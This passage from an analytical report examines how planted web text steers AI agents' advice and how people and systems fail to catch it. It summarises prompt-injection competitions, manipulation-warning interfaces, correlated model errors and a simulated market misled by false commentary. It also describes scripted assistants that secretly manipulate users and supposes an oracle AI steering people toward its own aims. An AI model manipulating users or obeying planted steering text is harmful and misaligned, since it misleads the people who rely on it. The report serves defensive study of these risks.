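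Their own tool scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the same cases. It examines the model's attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on earlier positions, without removing anything. A model can read an input without using it, so the tool learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. The researchers set it to miss about 1% of the inputs that an answer used. It then correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of the unused ones and added 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

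The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used for calibration. Attackers can deliberately write text that doesn't resemble them, so the figure doesn't limit how often attacks can succeed. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in these programs went unused, so even a perfect tool would leave most labels unchanged. For the chair purchase, for example, it would correctly report that the agent used B's page.

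### Showing sources and checking them

If the manager reads that A's delivery times are uncertain, it matters a great deal whether this claim comes from A or from B. Showing the source beside each statement would tell the manager which. Software should record the sources, because a steered model might also name the wrong one. This is easy when a separate isolated model reads each page, since the €210 can then only have come from B's page. When one model has read all three pages and writes a free-text recommendation, the software can only list all three as possible sources of every sentence.

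Zhang builds such a record into Agent libOS, where the runtime attaches immutable source references. These records can be used to explain a decision but never to authorise one. This separation is sensible because even a complete record of how the agent came to recommend B is not a reason to buy from B.

People may not use the sources they get. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had participants plan a trip with an assistant that favoured one of two hotels. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings, which participants could check through links for both hotels. Half of those who received no warning still chose the favoured hotel. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied manipulative advice from an assistant. Only 1.1% of participants' messages asked for sources or proof, although the interface stated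 that the assistant was manipulating them.

Putting the facts next to the recommendation therefore seems better than linking to them. A manager who sees "€210, from B's page" beside "€180, from A's page" can tell that B is more expensive without opening anything.

Software can also do some of the checking. In SA-CUA, a second model that has not seen the original answer can look up the same question on a site the user has approved. Ordinary software then compares the two answers. The question and the search terms must come from trusted text, or the attacker could choose which evidence the second model finds.

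The reference source must also be chosen carefully. Ubuntu's official package archive can confirm a package name because attackers can't register names there. An open index, where anyone can publish, shows only that the name exists. Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as a reference even though strangers can publish there too, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

For the purchase, the company could check a claim about delivery times by asking A or looking at its own records of past deliveries. But if the recommendation leaves out that A is cheaper, there is no false statement for such a check to find.

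### Interfaces that flag manipulation

Warnings about the assistant's behaviour might help with omissions and slanted wording. AI Watchdog, for example, is an animated dog beside a chat. A separate language model classifies each of the assistant's messages, and when it detects manipulation, the dog barks, names the suspected type and asks a question to make the user think again.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it with 150 people in the United States, 30 in each of five groups. Everyone used an assistant to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The assistant used ten scripted manipulations, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand, and the researchers measured how often people followed the steered suggestions.

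| Help for the participants | Followed steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a statistically significant difference, with 13% of people choosing the worse hotel compared with 50% of those who had no help. Requiring a reply didn't seem to help, perhaps because writing one takes attention away from the suggestion, but the difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant.

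People rarely recognised the manipulation. Across the whole study, 80% of participants never used the button for flagging a manipulative message, and those who saw warnings reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Participants in HAT-Lab also missed most attacks despite its interrupting alert, but they didn't have to act on what they noticed. The AI Watchdog results suggest that a warning can improve a decision even if the person can't say what was wrong.

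The warnings were far from accurate. The classifier agreed with the script on about 80% of messages, and people who could dismiss the warnings got an average of four alerts on messages that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. The main measure covers only steered suggestions, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice. Participants also didn't have to stay in the hotel or pay for it.

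Smith and colleagues tested an interface called DISARM on 488 people. It gives readers much more information than a bare "Sponsored" label like the one in the book experiment. Each participant asked for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money, from an assistant that secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. After the assistant's third reply, people using DISARM saw a notice that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply, and clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and named its hidden aim.

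Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 3.3 points towards the assistant's aim with DISARM, compared with 15.3 points without it. People using DISARM also trusted the assistant's intentions less, rating them 3.5 on a seven-point scale, versus 5.0 without it. Their intention to follow its advice fell too, but by less.

This is a large effect, but the interface had information that a real product wouldn't have. Before each reply, the assistant wrote down its planned tactic and hidden aim, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried a classifier that saw only the conversation, and it barely agreed with human judges, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other on what counts as manipulation,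 at 0.35 to 0.49, so the weak classifier is only part of the problem.

Every participant talked to a manipulative assistant, so the general notice was always accurate. The experiment can't separate the effect of the detailed explanations from the effect of simply telling people to be suspicious. If a company put the same notice on every recommendation, its managers might trust the honest ones less too.

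The purchasing agent would be a harder case for both interfaces. If B's page has convinced the agent that B is best, the agent has no secret plan for DISARM to display. AI Watchdog's classifier looks for brand bias, meaning several warm sentences about one option and a single plain one about another. A recommendation of B might well fit that pattern, but so might an honest recommendation of A. A warning could still be useful if it makes the manager open the three pages.

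### What supplier B can still influence

A company can combine several of these measures. The employee states the criteria before the agent opens any page. A separate isolated model extracts the price and warranty from each page, and ordinary code ranks the suppliers. The company then asks the winner for a binding quotation, and the manager sees all six numbers with their sources. If the models read the pages correctly, this protects the company from most of what B could write.

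| What B's page contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| A command to rank B first | It has no effect, and A wins |
| A comparison table of features outside the criteria | It has no effect, and A wins |
| A false price of €170 | B wins at first, but its quotation says €210, and the order goes to A |
| A genuine discount to €168 | B wins, as it should |

Selective truths can still get through if they fit the fields. Suppose B advertises its chairs at €175, the true price of a version without armrests, while A's €180 includes them. The isolated model reports €175, the quotation confirms it, and the code ranks B first, all without any error. The company can prevent this by asking for the price of a delivered chair with armrests, but only if somebody thinks of armrests before the agent starts. A good buyer who read both pages would probably notice the difference, so restricting the agent to numbers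 can also stop it from catching such tricks.

The choice of criteria is a larger gap, as when the employee asks only for "the best chairs for our office". A model that has not seen the pages can suggest criteria from general knowledge, much as SA-CUA works out an expected value. The agent can then add criteria from the pages, each with its source, and show how they change the ranking. The manager might learn that only B's page mentions lumbar support and that B wins only if lumbar support counts. The manager can then ask the staff whether they need it. B's page has still made the manager consider a feature that favours B, though, and drawbacks that all three suppliers prefer not to mention, such as the cost of spare parts, may never come up.

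Some decisions can't be reduced to a list of criteria. Suppose the company wants to redesign its office and asks the agent which of three architects best understands how its staff work. The useful evidence is in the proposals, and no number or date captures it. An isolated model could be limited to returning one of the three names, but a persuasive proposal could still determine which one. No trusted source contains the expected answer, and removing a proposal would remove the evidence about that architect. The agent can still help by quoting passages about the company's requirements and identifying the proposal each comes from. But a proposal could also influence which passages the agent chooses, so someone at the company still has to read all three.

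## When many decisions rest on the same reading

Most steered decisions do limited damage. Suppose 10,000 companies ask agents to compare the same three suppliers, A, B and C, and B's page steers every agent to choose B. If each company overpays by €6,000, together they lose €60 million. That is a large fraud, but each company survives it, can find the overpayment in its accounts, and can buy from A next year.

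Four conditions could turn steered advice into something much worse:

- Many agents read the same source, so one text reaches many decisions at once.
- The models make similar mistakes, so a second opinion from another model repeats the first.
- The decisions are hard to reverse, so finding the error later doesn't help.
- The reviewers all depend on one account, so they miss the same things.

A disaster doesn't need all four. A market panic can happen without any reviewers, and a single agent's summary could lead to a fatal accident at a chemical plant.

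### Three reviewers and one summary

Suppose a chemical plant is about to restart after repairs. A contractor wrote the maintenance file, and one page shows that a safety valve failed its test. Three engineers check the file, and any of them can stop the restart. If each engineer independently misses the failed test 30% of the time, all three miss it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose they read an agent's summary instead. In 20% of cases it omits the failed test, and then everyone misses it. In the other 80%, the engineers do as well as before. The probability that all three miss the fault is

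0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.2216

or about 22%. These inputs are invented, but they allow a comparison of different ways to organise the review.

| Who reads what | Calculation | Everyone misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three engineers read the file | 0.3³ | 2.7% |
| Three engineers read one summary | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³ | 22.2% |
| Ten engineers read one summary | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ | 20.0% |
| Two read the summary, one reads the file | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3³ | 8.2% |
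| Each reads a different summary, with independent omissions | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3)³ | 8.5% |

Adding seven engineers barely helps, because none of them can see what the summary leaves out. Having one of the original three read the file helps far more. If the contractor wrote the file so that agents would overlook the failed test, the 20% could also be much higher for this fault.

A summary can still be an improvement. If the file is so long that each engineer would miss the fault 80% of the time, all three would miss it 51% of the time, well above 22%. Engineers with the same training may also overlook the same things, so the 2.7% is probably too low.

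The result in the last row of the table holds only if the three summaries fail independently. If they always omitted the test in the same cases, it would be 22.2% again. Using a different model for each summary therefore helps only if the models make different mistakes.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

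The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole difference.

Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of asking several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If k judges make errors with an average correlation φ, they are worth about

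k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this is a rough estimate from ten sampled answers per question. "Wrong" here also means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, who were sometimes divided themselves.

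Even pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the maths problems, whereas 2.3% would be expected from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain.

Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Both accept the same false claim with probability

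p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, estimated ρ from the internal activity of 15 models. It averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, using two models from different families lowers the share that both accept only from 4.2% to 3.3%. If their errors were fully independent, it would be 1%. In the paper's data, this shared error was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. When the models' activity was read in another way, the shared error was slightly higher across families.

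These are all ordinary mistakes on test questions, with no attacker involved. For steering, it matters more whether a text that misleads one model also misleads others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those that beat the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker who can mislead the most robust model may be able to mislead many others with the same text. But the competition counted harmful actions that the agent concealed, and attacks that steer an agent's advice may transfer between models differently.

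Researchers also disagree about how much different models' open-ended answers, such as recommendations, resemble each other. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that these answers are strikingly alike. They found that much of the measured similarity came from the models answering the same question, but some remained, and they leave open whether the claim is true.

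### Systemic traps

Franklin and colleagues use the term "systemic traps" for content that exploits the collective behavior of many agents. They describe five kinds, but the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Trap | What the attacker tries to cause | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Agents all rush for the same limited resource | Game theory and studies of simpler learning agents |
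| Interdependence cascade | Agents react to each other until a small disturbance becomes a crash | The 2010 Flash Crash, and an experiment in which an attack spread from one agent to nearly all others |
| Tacit collusion | Competing agents keep prices high without communicating | Pricing algorithms that learned to do this |
| Compositional fragments | Harmless-looking pieces become an attack when agents combine them | Related attacks on single models |
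| Sybil attack | One actor poses as many agents to sway a group | Fake agents that pushed a group towards a wrong answer, and fake drivers that misled navigation apps |

Franklin and colleagues call systemic traps "a more theoretical attack surface" and say that there is "some preliminary evidence" for them. Franklin sounded more certain on X, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks (reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*). Both statements can be true if a proof of concept includes attacks on simpler systems. But none of the evidence in the table shows someone causing a large-scale failure among language-model agents in real use. The Flash Crash, for example, involved older trading programs and no planted text.

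The closest experiment is a simulated stock market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set the true value of a single stock at 100, raised it to 120, then cut it to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the others were language models that saw an estimate of the true value. When the models received accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of traders that were models increased. The models' similar behaviour helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

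Every model then received the same false commentary, which stated that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and instructed them to trade on a lower one. When only models traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding more models increased the pricing error because they all made the same mistake at once.

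This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but weak evidence about real markets. The simulation had one stock, each run used only one kind of model, and the researchers ran each condition just three times. Every comment the models saw was false, and they had no way to check. A real attacker would have to reach many different traders and outweigh every accurate report.

### Answers that act through people

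*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses a related danger from an "oracle", an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. An oracle might be safer than an AI that can act freely, but if it had aims of its own, it could still pursue them by giving answers that lead people to act on its behalf. It could shape every answer to serve those aims and plan across many conversations. The agent that recommends B may have no such aims and may be trying to help throughout. Outsiders mislead it only when it reads or remembers their text, and they want different things, so their influence may partly cancel out. In both cases the harm comes from people believing an answer, but the remedies differ, because making sure that a model has good aims doesn't stop it from believing a false maintenance file.

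### What limits the damage

Agents often read different sources. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) examined 528 web pages that four AI search engines cited on one day. Of these, 509 were cited by only one engine, and none were cited by all four. This makes it harder for a single page to reach every agent, although different pages can repeat the same claim. However, the sample was small, and *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that each platform relies heavily on a small set of websites, some of which several platforms share.

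Competing sources offer little protection on subjects that few people write about. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. His article in the Namibian Sun, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, sometimes noting that it might be a joke, while Claude was not fooled. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the models had nothing to compare the page with.

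Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a similar conclusion about Russian disinformation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories and concluded that the chatbots referred to disinformation sites because of gaps in the available information, not because of successful manipulation. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, according to a University of Technology Sydney summary (UTS, 2025). This is reassuring for much-discussed subjects, though the study was small. The contractor's maintenance file is more like the hot-dog ranking, because the plant may have no other record of the valve test.

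Shared training data could also reduce the variety of sources. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from propaganda networks in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. Researchers could sometimes get a major model to reproduce it almost word for word. Text in a shared archive can reach several models before any of them searches the web, though these findings do not show that the propaganda changes ordinary answers.

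Institutions and markets also give people time to notice mistakes. If every company orders from B, B will run out of chairs or raise its prices, and agents comparing suppliers the next week will see this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' choices. The agents' agreement was extreme on the first day, but whether it lasted depended on the market's rules. Delay helps only if new information arrives before the damage is done, so waiting a month won't save the chemical plant if the engineers just reread the same summary.

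Widespread use of one model can make faults easier to find. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to trace to one shared algorithm than to many interacting ones. Likewise, if thousands of companies use the same purchasing agent, one researcher who discovers that it favours B can warn them all. But Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm loses the information that independent judgements would provide. They suggest combining several algorithms into one, though it is unclear whether this is practical.

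The best protection is evidence that doesn't come from the agent. An engineer can test the valve again, and a bank's regulator can examine its accounts. Important decisions often require such checks already, which makes a catastrophe from one steered summary much less likely than the 22% might suggest. It is hard to say how much less likely, because there is little evidence on how many of these decisions rest mainly on an agent's account, or how often reviewers open the originals. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), for example, explores the dangers through scenarios and doesn't measure how often they occur. Existing checks could also weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. If another agent summarises the new valve test before the engineers see it, they depend on a model's reading again.
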